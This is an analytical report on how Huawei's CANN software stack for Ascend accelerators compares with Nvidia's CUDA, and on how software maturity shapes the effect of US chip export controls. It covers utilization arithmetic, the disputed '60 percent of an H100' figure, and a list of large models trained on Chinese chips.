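# Chinese AI chip software and the force of chip export controls

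## AI chips, the software that runs them, and what the export controls restrict

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones, its graphics processing units (GPUs), and the Chinese company Huawei makes a competing line called Ascend. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful accelerators to China. It has since tightened controls on the machines, memory and manufacturing services needed to make these chips.

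Hardware accounts for only part of the export controls' effect. A model's code runs on a chip through a stack of software: a framework, compiler, libraries, communication software and driver. For more than a decade, AI developers wrote mostly for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform, which runs only on Nvidia chips. A Chinese laboratory cut off from Nvidia therefore lost both the chips and much of the value of its existing code, which ran badly or not at all on Chinese accelerators. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). As CANN improves, the controls lose whatever force they drew from software, though it is unclear how much that was.

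Laboratories need accelerators at every stage of developing and running a model. During training, the model processes a very large amount of text while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A large training run can use thousands of chips together for weeks. Post-training adapts the trained model with more examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and an algorithm adjusts the parameters based on how each answer scores. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests.

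### One multiplication, from PyTorch to the chip

Most of the arithmetic at every stage is matrix multiplication. To multiply a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns, a chip computes M × N sums of K products each. That makes 2 × M × N × K operations, since the industry counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices therefore takes about 137 billion operations.

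Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison for AI chips. Nvidia lists its peak rate for 16-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion operations per second, but that figure assumes a pattern of zeros in the data that lets the chip skip half the work. Without those zeros, the peak is about 990 trillion, and at that rate the multiplication takes 0.14 milliseconds.

That time assumes the numbers arrive as fast as the circuits can use them. The matrices sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory beside the processor, from which an H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second. If the chip fetched both numbers from HBM for every multiplication, it would move some 275 billion bytes and take about 82 milliseconds, nearly 600 times as long. Programmers avoid this by cutting the matrices into tiles small enough for the fast memory on the processor itself and using each tile many times before fetching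 the next. The small program that carries out an operation like this on an accelerator is called a kernel. A good kernel can run enormously faster than a careless one on the same hardware, so a chip's value depends heavily on its software.

Most developers never write a kernel. They work in PyTorch, an open-source framework developed at Meta, where multiplying two matrices takes one line, `C = A @ B`. If the matrices are on an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch calls one of Nvidia's libraries. The library picks a kernel that suits the size of the matrices and the number format, and the CUDA runtime and driver place it in the GPU's queue. The kernel divides the work among many blocks of threads. Each block copies its tiles into fast shared memory, feeds them to the Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply small matrices) and writes its piece of the result back to HBM.

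The same line of Python can run on an Ascend chip through Huawei's adapter, torch_npu, which maps PyTorch's operators onto CANN kernels (Yu, 2026, *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*). CANN's runtime then sends the kernel to the chip. There, according to *AscendCraft* (2026), a scalar unit handles program flow, a vector unit works element by element, and a cube unit multiplies matrices. Dedicated transfer engines move tiles from HBM into the buffers around the cube unit and carry the product back. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ascend to Science*, find a GPU counterpart for every step, but stress that an Ascend programmer has to specify much more of the data movement and of where each piece of work runs.

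A large model does not fit on one chip, so a stack also needs a library that lets chips exchange partial results. The layers correspond roughly as follows.

| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch through torch_npu, or Huawei's own MindSpore |
| Libraries of ready-made operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN operator library |
| Language for new kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C, Bisheng C++ |
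| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Launching work on the chip | CUDA runtime and driver | CANN runtime and driver |
| Matrix circuits | Tensor Cores | Cube units |

### Why CUDA code does not simply move

A compiled CUDA program consists of instructions for Nvidia's processors, which an Ascend chip cannot execute. Recompiling the source does not help, because it describes the work in terms of Nvidia's threads and thread groups. According to *AgenticCANN* (2026), a programmer using Ascend C instead divides the data by hand into tiles that fit a small buffer, manages queues so that transfer and calculation overlap, and inserts explicit barriers between the stages. In an example from *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (2026), even the code for the hyperbolic tangent, a one-word function in PyTorch, includes a kernel with its own queues and buffers, a binding that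 registers the kernel with PyTorch, and model code that calls it.

PyTorch hides all this as long as CANN already has a good kernel for every operation in the model, which is often not the case for new models. *CANN Bench* (2026) notes that each new model family introduces variants of attention, the operation through which a language model relates the words of a text to one another, that someone has to re-tile and reschedule for Ascend. On Nvidia hardware, PyTorch's own compiler can generate a missing kernel when needed. Yu found no equivalent in the Ascend serving software, so operations that the library does not cover fall back to running one at a time. In July 2026 he reported that moving two demanding serving jobs to a machine with 16 Ascend chips was "far from a recompile" and required twelve patches to the serving software's source code.

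Nvidia's lead in software also comes from an early start and a large base of users. McMahon, in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, traces it to 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA for scientific computing. Most people then bought GPUs for video games, and those gaming cards gave CUDA an installed base from the start. Nvidia made the platform free to use and sent engineers to help researchers port their algorithms. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network for recognizing images, was built with CUDA on Nvidia GPUs, and deep learning grew up on the same combination. PyTorch's developers still test and tune new features on CUDA first, and its standard installation is set up for Nvidia chips. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which developers optimize for the chips that most people own, and the growing stock of optimized code gives people a reason to buy more of those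 chips.

Chinese laboratories were part of this cycle too. Their engineers had learned CUDA, and the open-source code they built on assumed it. A laboratory that moved to Ascend had to pay for the rewriting itself and put up with less mature libraries, while much of the benefit (bugs found, kernels written, questions answered on forums) went to laboratories that moved later. So each had a reason to stay with Nvidia as long as it could get the chips, even where a Chinese chip was on sale. For example, McMahon notes that DeepSeek, one of China's leading laboratories, trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips, and that Ascend chips were used later to serve a smaller version of it.

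### What the United States controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, issued the first rule in the series, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022. Citing China's military modernization, it required licences for advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and items bound for Chinese supercomputers. The rule also restricted chip-making equipment, so from the beginning the controls covered both advanced chips and the means of making substitutes.

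A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the criteria for restricting chips. The 2022 rule had relied partly on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others. According to Mondaq, the Bureau replaced that criterion with performance density, meaning performance per square millimetre of silicon. It also widened the list of restricted chip-making machines and extended the licence requirement for chips to more than 40 countries through which they might reach China. It announced a presumption of denial for applications from China itself, which an administration can later relax for one chip or one buyer without rewriting the whole system.

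The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes two further controls. HBM sold separately from a processor now has its own entry on the control list. Since January 2025, foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs, have also had to treat any advanced logic chip as a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. Their evidence can include a statement from an authorized designer, a status closed to any company with a Chinese parent, or a transistor count below 30 billion. Huawei can therefore design an accelerator freely, but a foreign foundry subject to American law needs a licence to manufacture a large one for it.

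The gap in the controls that stayed open longest was rented computing power. The 2023 rule barred chip exports to third countries for entities headquartered in China, but it did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore that rented out time on its chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computational capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, in guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, now requires a licence for remote access where the volume is significant. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the controls expanded in a clear direction over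 the four years, although "in fits and starts". The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, for example, set out a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced and formally withdrew in the November rule.

### How the rules measure a chip

The control list sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). The definition is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and bit length is the number of bits in the numbers it multiplies. The factor of 2 reflects the convention of counting each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the peak rate on the data sheet. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them, excluding rates that depend on skipping zeros.

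The H100's TPP with 16-bit numbers is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers, the rate doubles and the length halves, so the TPP is the same. This is more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest category starts. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also falls into that category if its performance density is 5.92 or more, which at that TPP means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. Without the density test, a buyer could combine several small, uncontrolled chips to match the power of one controlled chip.

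Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies, or pieces of silicon. Xue and colleagues give each die a peak of 378.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one die alone has a TPP of about 6,060. Analysts who add up different chips often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match their peak performance. Based on peak 16-bit performance, a complete 910C equals about 0.77 H100e.

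TPP and H100e are based on a chip's theoretical peak performance and don't account for software. If Huawei doubled the speed of every CANN kernel, an Ascend chip's TPP would not change, but its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) would rise. MFU is the rate at which chips do the arithmetic a model strictly needs, divided by their peak rate. Effective compute is the capacity a set of chips has left after losses to software, communication and downtime. It excludes gains from better training algorithms, which reduce the computation needed for a given result on any chip.

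### Leverage and maturity

An export control's leverage is the difference it makes to the computation Chinese laboratories can use, together with the bargaining power that comes from being able to tighten or relax it. An example with invented numbers shows how software affects this leverage. Suppose that without controls Chinese laboratories would buy 100,000 H100s and use 40 percent of their peak capacity. Under the controls they instead get domestic chips with the peak capacity of 50,000 H100s, and poor software limits them to using 25 percent of it. Their useful output is then equal to that of 12,500 fully used H100s, compared with 40,000 without the controls. If the domestic software improves to match Nvidia's 40 percent, their output rises by 60 percent to 20,000, which closes about a quarter of the gap. If domestic chips were plentiful and their software very poor, better software would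 close most of the gap, so the effect of software on leverage depends heavily on the real numbers.

Whether a stack is mature enough depends on the user's needs, and it can pass one test of maturity while failing another. Large runs have to finish without crashes or silent numerical errors that ruin weeks of work. They also have to run efficiently, which utilization measures. Finally, ordinary teams have to be able to switch to the stack without much extra work or on-site help from Huawei engineers. Yu's two jobs did eventually run, and the benchmark scores for one of them matched or exceeded the reference, but a team that must first write twelve patches has not switched easily. A rich laboratory with a strong engineering group may not care much about that. Hundreds of smaller companies probably do, and they account for much of the demand that sustains a software ecosystem.

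As Chinese stacks come closer to passing all three, do the export controls lose all their force, or only the part that came from CUDA? Most estimates of China's computing power start from counts of chips and their peak performance. How much should those estimates change when the software improves but the chips stay the same? The United States could also try to control software as it controls chips, but software costs almost nothing to copy, and Bruegel reports that Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open-source the CANN toolkit. Could a licence requirement still restrict anything that matters?

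## How software changes the useful output of a chip

Five quantities determine how much useful computation a set of chips delivers:

Effective compute = number of chips × peak rate × MFU × share of time running × time

Export controls affect the number of chips and their peak rate, which are both set by manufacturing. Software affects MFU and the share of time running, which is the fraction of a run's calendar time spent on work the laboratory keeps. Poor software can also reduce the total time available for useful computation if engineers must first spend months getting a model to work. Useful output is the product of these quantities, so doubling MFU raises it as much as doubling the number of chips. But MFU can't exceed 100 percent, and in practice it stays far below that.

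### Counting the arithmetic in a training run

To calculate MFU, engineers first need the amount of arithmetic that the model strictly requires. For training, they usually estimate it as

Operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. When a token passes through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model, which takes about four more operations per parameter, two to carry the error back to earlier layers and two to compute the change to the parameter. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts, so the parameters in the other experts are not "active" for that token.

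Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI, is a convenient example because the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains every quantity in the formula. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining required 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.34 × 10²⁴ operations. Reflection used 6,144 of Nvidia's B300-generation chips, each with a peak of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that peak, the chips would have finished in 2.8 days, but the run took 21.9 days.

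MFU averaged 18 percent, and 77 percent of the time went into work that Reflection kept, so the run turned about 14 percent of the chips' theoretical capacity into training. Multiplying 6,144 chips by 2,250 trillion operations per second, 0.18 and 0.77 gives 1.92 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. Over 20.2 days, that is 3.34 × 10²⁴ operations, which matches the estimate. The 20.2 days exclude 1.7 days when the cluster did other work. Including them gives 3.63 × 10²⁴, so the match depends on how Reflection counted those days.

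An MFU figure also depends on which arithmetic is included. Reflection leaves out the arithmetic inside the attention operation, which added only about 2 percent in pretraining. It reports an MFU of 7.7 percent for a later stage with contexts of 512,000 tokens, but attention takes up a much larger share of the work on long texts, so that figure probably understates how busy the chips were.

### Utilization on Nvidia chips

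Even with CUDA's long head start, Nvidia's customers can end up using less than half of the computing power they pay for. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, trained Llama 3 70B, a Meta model in which every parameter is active, on H100s. According to a summary of its *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), MFU in 8-bit arithmetic was 38.1 percent on 64 chips and 35.5 percent on 2,048. Beam's pretraining reached 21 percent when it was running steadily, but averaged 18 percent because the chips took a while to get back to full speed after each restart.

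Beam's low MFU may reflect the model's design and the chip's high peak rather than bad engineering. A mixture-of-experts model has to send tokens between chips to reach the right experts, and each expert then does a fairly small multiplication. The B300 also has more than twice the H100's peak, so the same delay wastes more potential arithmetic. Even so, 21 percent of a B300's peak is about 470 trillion useful operations per second, and an Ascend 910C would have to run at 63 percent of its own peak to match that. A 910C cluster with an MFU of 30 percent would have a higher MFU than Beam's but deliver less than half as much useful computation per chip.

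Software can make a large difference to training speed even when the chips and the model stay the same. In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 16 Nvidia A100s with two well-known frameworks that both run on CUDA, TorchTitan and Megatron-LM, and used an automated search to tune each over 15 rounds. TorchTitan's best time per training step was 1.50 seconds, 3.4 times as long as Megatron-LM's 0.44. With TorchTitan's best settings, Megatron-LM took 1.3 seconds per step, so most of its advantage depended on finding settings that suited it.

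Nvidia's software also leaves much of the hardware's capacity unused in serving. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* considers a server with eight B200 chips generating text for a single user with the Chinese model GLM-5. The server can read 64 trillion bytes per second from memory and needs to read about 21 billion for each token, which would allow some 3,000 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis finds that GPUs fall far short of this rate because they lose time launching and synchronizing many small kernels. CANN could therefore match CUDA while still having losses of this size.

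### Losses to software and losses to hardware

Slow kernels are the most obvious software loss, but poor overlap between computation and communication also reduces a chip's useful output. Chips should already be calculating something else while they exchange the results of one step. Reflection found that a kernel from one of Nvidia's own libraries, used to rescale numbers between layers, took up so many of the chip's processors that the communication kernels had to wait. Replacing it with a version from another Nvidia library made each training step 10 percent shorter. However, Ding and colleagues found that some mixture-of-experts runs took longer despite more overlap, because the way the engineers had divided the model created extra traffic.

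Some of the time lost to crashes and slow restarts is also due to software. Beam's pretraining had 103 recoveries, roughly one every 4.7 hours. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step and another 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of normal speed. Reflection estimates that a typical restart loses about an hour in total. Before the last fifth of the training steps, its engineers changed how often the system saved its progress and improved the detection of faulty hardware, among other fixes. The share of time spent running rose from 73.2 to 92.3 percent. That last stretch took only 3.4 days, so luck may have helped, but a gain of that size adds as much output as 26 percent more chips.

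Other losses come from the chip itself. A kernel can't read memory faster than the hardware allows, so an operation that does little arithmetic on each byte leaves the arithmetic circuits idle. Dividing a chip's peak arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations per byte needed to keep it busy. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 3.2 trillion bytes per second for the 910C, or 235 operations per byte. The H100 needs roughly 300 and the B200 about 280, so the 910C has slightly more memory bandwidth relative to its peak arithmetic rate than either Nvidia chip.

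The 910C has slower links to other chips than its Nvidia counterparts. Blablová and Rahman give it 540 billion bytes per second, compared with 900 billion for the H100 and 1,800 billion for the B200. Relative to peak arithmetic, the 910C has about a fifth less bandwidth than the H100. How much this slows training depends on the job. Ding and colleagues replayed recordings of real A100 training steps in a simulator with better networks. Doubling the bandwidth between servers shortened steps by up to 28.7 percent. Doubling the number of chips joined by the fastest links shortened them by about half in two small jobs. Jobs on 128 and 256 chips gained less than 4 percent, because arithmetic already took up most of their time. Slow links could therefore account for much of the low MFU in one Ascend run and very little in another.

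Memory bandwidth matters most when a model generates text. With one user and 16-bit numbers, the chip fetches two bytes for each active parameter and does two operations with them, or one operation per byte. A 910C needs 235 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully busy, so more than 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity sits idle even with a perfect kernel. Serving many users at once uses more of that capacity, because the chip can use each parameter several times after fetching it. According to the research institute Epoch AI, two versions of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 share the same compute die, but the 950PR reads 1.6 trillion bytes per second and the 950DT reads 4 trillion. If memory is the bottleneck, the 950DT can be up to 2.5 times as fast with the same software.

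Number formats set another limit. DeepSeek trains its models with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which double an H100's peak rate. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that the 910C has no native FP8 support. Programmers can convert a finished model to another format, but they can't add FP8 circuits to the chip.

Hardware and software losses overlap. Slow links leave more communication to hide, so they require better software. Developers can also shape a model to suit a chip. Reflection halved the size of Beam's attention heads partly because more kernels supported the smaller size, and it divided the work among chips to fit the layout of Nvidia's racks. A Chinese laboratory could do the same for Ascend and recover some of what looks like a hardware loss. Still, when a Chinese cluster runs at 20 percent MFU, CANN accounts for only part of the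 missing 80 percent, so Huawei's programmers could not recover all of it by improving CANN.

### Why the gain from better software has a ceiling

Suppose the number of chips, their peak rate and the time all stay the same. The gain from better software is then

Gain = (new MFU × new share running) ÷ (old MFU × old share running)

If the share of time running also stays the same, the earlier example's rise from 25 to 40 percent MFU multiplies output by 1.6. Perfect software and hardware would multiply it by 4, but no real training run comes near that. Blablová and Rahman report that SemiAnalysis measured H100s at 700 to 750 trillion operations per second, or 70 to 75 percent of their peak, even when they ran only large matrix multiplications. A complete training run that matched this would multiply output by 3 at most, and it would have to lose almost no time to communication and memory reads.

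The gain also comes only once. Raising MFU from 25 to 40 percent multiplies a laboratory's useful output by 1.6 but leaves little room for further gains. A laboratory that increases its number of chips by 60 percent a year gets that factor every year, or about 10 after five years. The software improvement carries over to chips bought later, so better software and more chips reinforce each other, but software can't make up for a gap in chip supply that keeps growing.

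Software can produce much larger gains when initial performance is very low. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked how well Nvidia, AMD and Huawei systems served a newly released DeepSeek model, and reported a 100-fold performance improvement in 26 days. A 100-fold speedup on the same hardware is only possible if the first version delivered less than 1 percent of what the hardware could do. Many new models start out slow like this because the best kernels for them don't exist yet. These early gains are therefore a poor guide to how much a stack can still improve after it has run similar models well for a year.

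### When software decides whether a run finishes

The ceiling applies to a software stack that already works. If a large training run can't finish, its useful output is close to zero, and the difference between that and a completed model can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage.

The Beam figures illustrate how abruptly this can happen. Reflection's 6,144 chips had an interruption about every 4.7 hours. If a cluster had ten times as many chips and was interrupted ten times as often, it would stop about every 28 minutes. If each restart took ten minutes and the system saved its progress every half hour, the run would need 40 minutes without a crash to save anything new. With crashes at random times, about three restarts in four would fail before reaching that point. The chips would be as fast as before, but the cluster would spend most of its time repeating the same work.

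Better software can move this threshold by saving progress more often, finding a broken machine sooner, or replacing it without stopping all the others. It can't remove hardware faults, and Blablová and Rahman describe Chinese-made chips as prone to defects. Yuchen Jin, an AI engineer and commentator, saw reliability over long training runs as Chinese processors' critical weakness, according to Tom's Hardware's early 2025 article *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference performance*.

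A training run can also finish but produce a bad model if a kernel returns slightly wrong numbers and nobody notices. Such errors occur on Nvidia chips too. Reflection found a correctness problem in a widely used attention kernel when it moved to Nvidia's newest generation of chips, which was another reason it changed the size of Beam's attention heads. It could switch to a size that other people had already tested. Fewer people have tested a younger software stack, so a laboratory that uses one has to find more of these errors itself.

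For the export controls, getting past this threshold probably matters more than any later improvement in MFU. Until large training runs finish reliably on Ascend chips, a laboratory may be able to use the chips for serving and small experiments but still depend on Nvidia for its largest models. Once they do, it no longer depends on Nvidia for those models, and further progress in software brings the bounded gains described in the previous section.

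### Engineers and delay

MFU doesn't measure how many people were needed to reach it. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to port their CUDA training code to CANN and keep it running. Reflection, by contrast, could download much of what it needed, including open-source kernels for attention and for sending tokens to experts, and did the work of fitting them together itself. Yu's twelve patches for two serving jobs are a small example of the work that a team on Ascend may have to do first.

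The formula can account for delay. If a laboratory has a cluster for twelve months and loses the first two to porting, it gets ten months of useful work. At 30 percent MFU, those ten months produce as much as twelve months at 25 percent, so the delay cancels an improvement of five percentage points. The loss can be greater if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime. Rewriting kernels also takes up scarce engineers who could be designing the next model.

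This makes published MFU figures hard to compare. Ding and colleagues complain that public rankings often compare a carefully tuned system with one running on standard settings. In their own tests, 15 rounds of automated search made Megatron-LM up to 19 times faster than it was with its starting settings. An MFU that Huawei's specialists achieve on a Huawei cluster is therefore good evidence of what the hardware and CANN can do together, but a company with five engineers might get a much lower figure in its first month.

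### Does the Ascend 910C reach 60 percent of an H100?

The best-known figure for the performance of Huawei's chips is that a 910C reaches 60 percent of an H100's performance. No published test supports it, although analysts and journalists have used it as if it came from a careful benchmark.

The claim spread in early 2025, after Huawei began to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 on its cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* quotes a post on X in which Jin gave the 60 percent figure for inference and attributed it to "developers [sic] experience". He added that hand-written kernels would do better. The article calls Jin an industry figure and doesn't connect him with DeepSeek. The later and more widely cited Tom's Hardware article calls him "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin" and credits the figure to testing by DeepSeek. It doesn't specify the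 model, number format, number of users or speed in tokens per second.

Other accounts don't supply the missing details. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* traces the claim to an article on the WeChat account AGIHunt and words it as "up to 60 percent", which would make it a best case. XPU.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void* refers to DeepSeek reports that have since been deleted, and notes that details are unavailable. DeepSeek may well have run a test, but without the details nobody can tell what the 60 percent is a percentage of, which affects what the figure implies about CANN.

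| What the test might have compared | H100 | 60 percent of that | Share of the 910C's own peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, with the H100 at its theoretical peak | 989 trillion operations/s | 593 trillion | 79% |
| 16-bit arithmetic, with the H100 at its measured speed | about 720 trillion operations/s | 432 trillion | 57% |
| Memory bandwidth, with the H100 at its theoretical peak | 3.35 trillion bytes/s | 2.0 trillion | 63% |

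Blablová and Rahman use the first reading and conclude that the 910C reached about 80 percent of its theoretical peak. That is hard to believe, because the H100 reaches only about 73 percent of its peak on large matrix multiplications. It would mean that CANN got a larger share of peak speed out of Huawei's chip than CUDA gets out of Nvidia's, while developers were complaining about CANN's bugs and crashes. Their calculation compares a real speed with a theoretical peak.

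The second reading compares both chips at 16-bit precision. The 910C has 76 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak, so the hardware would explain 24 points of the 40-point shortfall and lower utilization the other 16. Raising the 910C's utilization from 57 percent to the H100's 73 percent would make it about 1.27 times as fast. But this assumes that arithmetic was the bottleneck, and in serving it often isn't. If memory bandwidth was the bottleneck in the test, nearly the whole shortfall would come from software or from communication between chips, because the two chips have almost equal bandwidth on paper.

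It's also possible that the figure started as a comparison of data sheets. XPU.pub notes that 60 percent is in line with the two chips' relative peak rates. TrendForce (2025) repeats a range of 60 to 70 percent next to a peak of 320 trillion operations per second for the 910C, which is only a third of an H100's. If 320 trillion is the rate of one of the 910C's two dies, the whole chip's peak would be 640 trillion, or 65 percent of an H100's. That would explain the range even if no one had run a model, though it is only a guess.

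The 60 percent figure isn't fixed. Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow later reported that CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, served DeepSeek-R1 faster than systems with H800s or H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. Huawei has an interest in that result, but the result shows how much the comparison can change with a different system and more tuning. In a leaked transcript that Tech Buzz China discusses, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly equated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators with about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series chips. That four-to-one ratio is another rule of thumb, and it depends on which Huawei chips he meant.

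The 60 percent figure nevertheless remains in use. In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* attributed it to "earlier DeepSeek testing". The figure is at best an early impression of inference performance, so it can't be used for training performance. It also reflects both hardware and software, so an analyst who converts a 910C to 0.77 H100e and then multiplies by 0.6 to allow for bad software counts the hardware gap twice.

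## Which models have been trained on Chinese chips

By late 2026, Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, had claimed to have trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from scratch on Chinese chips. China's top AI laboratories still relied on Nvidia chips for their flagship models, especially in the intensive early stage of training, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times carried in November 2026.

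"Trained on Chinese chips" can describe very different amounts of work. Full pretraining starts from random numbers and takes trillions of tokens. In partial pretraining, Chinese chips do part of that run and other chips do the rest. Post-training starts from a finished model and usually needs far fewer tokens, so it is a much easier test of a chip and its software.

| Model | Who ran it | Parameters | Work on Chinese chips | Chips | Who reports it |
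|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (May 2025) | Huawei | 718 billion | All stages of training | About 6,000 Ascends | Huawei |
| R2 (2025) | DeepSeek | Unknown | Training, abandoned | Ascend 910 series | Financial Times |
| TeleChat3 (December 2025) | China Telecom | Up to the trillion range | Training | Ascend clusters | The developer |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (June 2026) | Huawei and three research institutions | 1.6 trillion | Post-training | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Shenzhen government |
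| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | Meituan | 1.6 trillion | Full pretraining and post-training | About 50,000, maker unnamed | Meituan |
| Next Qwen models | Alibaba | Unknown | Training under way, stage unclear | Alibaba's own | Alibaba's chief executive |
| V5 | DeepSeek | Unknown | Pretraining, planned or under way | Ascend 950 | Press, unnamed sources |

No outsider appears to have published an audit of any of these training runs, but some developers published enough figures for a reader to check whether they are consistent with each other.

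### Huawei's own models

Huawei published two papers in the spring of 2025 about training its Pangu models on its Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), published a month later, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, which Huawei considers comparable to DeepSeek's R1.

Huawei trained the larger model on about 6,000 Ascend processors at an MFU of 30.0 percent and processed 1.46 million tokens per second. Its baseline was an MFU of 18.9 percent and 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 processors. Output per processor therefore rose about 1.6-fold without a better chip.

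Much of the gain came from handling communication differently. Chips in the same server exchange data faster than chips in different servers, but the usual method for sending tokens to experts treats both routes alike. Huawei's engineers separated communication within servers from communication between them, and overlapped both with computation. They also saved memory by recalculating some intermediate results when needed and moving others to the host computer's memory. Since some experts receive many more tokens than others, the system predicted the load and moved experts between chips to balance it.

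The team also designed the model around the chip. It wrote a simulator of an Ascend 910B cluster, used it to compare about 10,000 possible designs and chose one with 61 layers, each 7,680 numbers wide. In the simulation, this design trained nearly 15 percent faster than an otherwise identical one with 66 layers. The simulator slightly underestimated training time (it predicted 15.49 seconds for a step that took 17.20), but that matters little for ranking designs.

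Specialists at Huawei, which makes the chip and writes CANN, achieved the 30 percent figure with a model the company had chosen to suit both.

China Telecom's *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a customer's experience instead. The state-owned operator reports that it scaled its models to the trillion-parameter range on Ascend clusters, after building its own procedures for checking numerical accuracy and a mathematical optimizer for dividing a model among chips. It calls the result a mature solution for domestic hardware. But switching took considerable work, since the team had to build these tools itself, and a state-owned company has reasons to use Chinese chips even when they cost more.

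### DeepSeek gives up on Ascend for R2

The Financial Times reported the best-known failure in August 2025. DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips and had given up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, which relays the report, Chinese authorities had persuaded DeepSeek to switch to them. The company ran into unstable performance, slow links between chips and limitations in CANN. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference.

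DeepSeek has never confirmed this, and nobody outside the company knows how many chips it used, how far the training run got or which Ascend system it tried. Of the three reported problems, the slow links are the one that better software could help least.

Tom's Hardware suggests that DeepSeek may have started working with CANN only that spring and had too little time to move its programs over from CUDA. That would explain why DeepSeek, one of China's best engineering teams, could not train R2 on Ascend a few months after Huawei had trained a 718-billion-parameter model there. Huawei's engineers knew the stack and could change it, whereas DeepSeek had built its software around Nvidia. On this reading, DeepSeek's trouble with R2 reflects the difficulty of switching in 2025 more than a limit of the chips, though the report doesn't rule out a hardware problem.

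In September 2025, the Taipei Times (2025) relayed a report by The Information that DeepSeek was still training some models on Huawei's Ascend chips, while keeping Nvidia's for its largest and most powerful ones.

### Post-training DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in April 2026. It used Chinese chips only for inference, according to *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026). Huawei has said that part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model in the family, ran on its Ascend chips. That could mean a long stretch of pretraining or a short round of post-training, so the statement doesn't show that Ascend chips can pretrain a large model.

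In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced on social media that a team had completed full-parameter post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). Huawei's partners were three research institutions in the city: the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute (SLAI) and Harbin Institute of Technology's local campus. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a July paper on full-parameter post-training of the V4 family on Huawei hardware, appears to be the technical account of this work.

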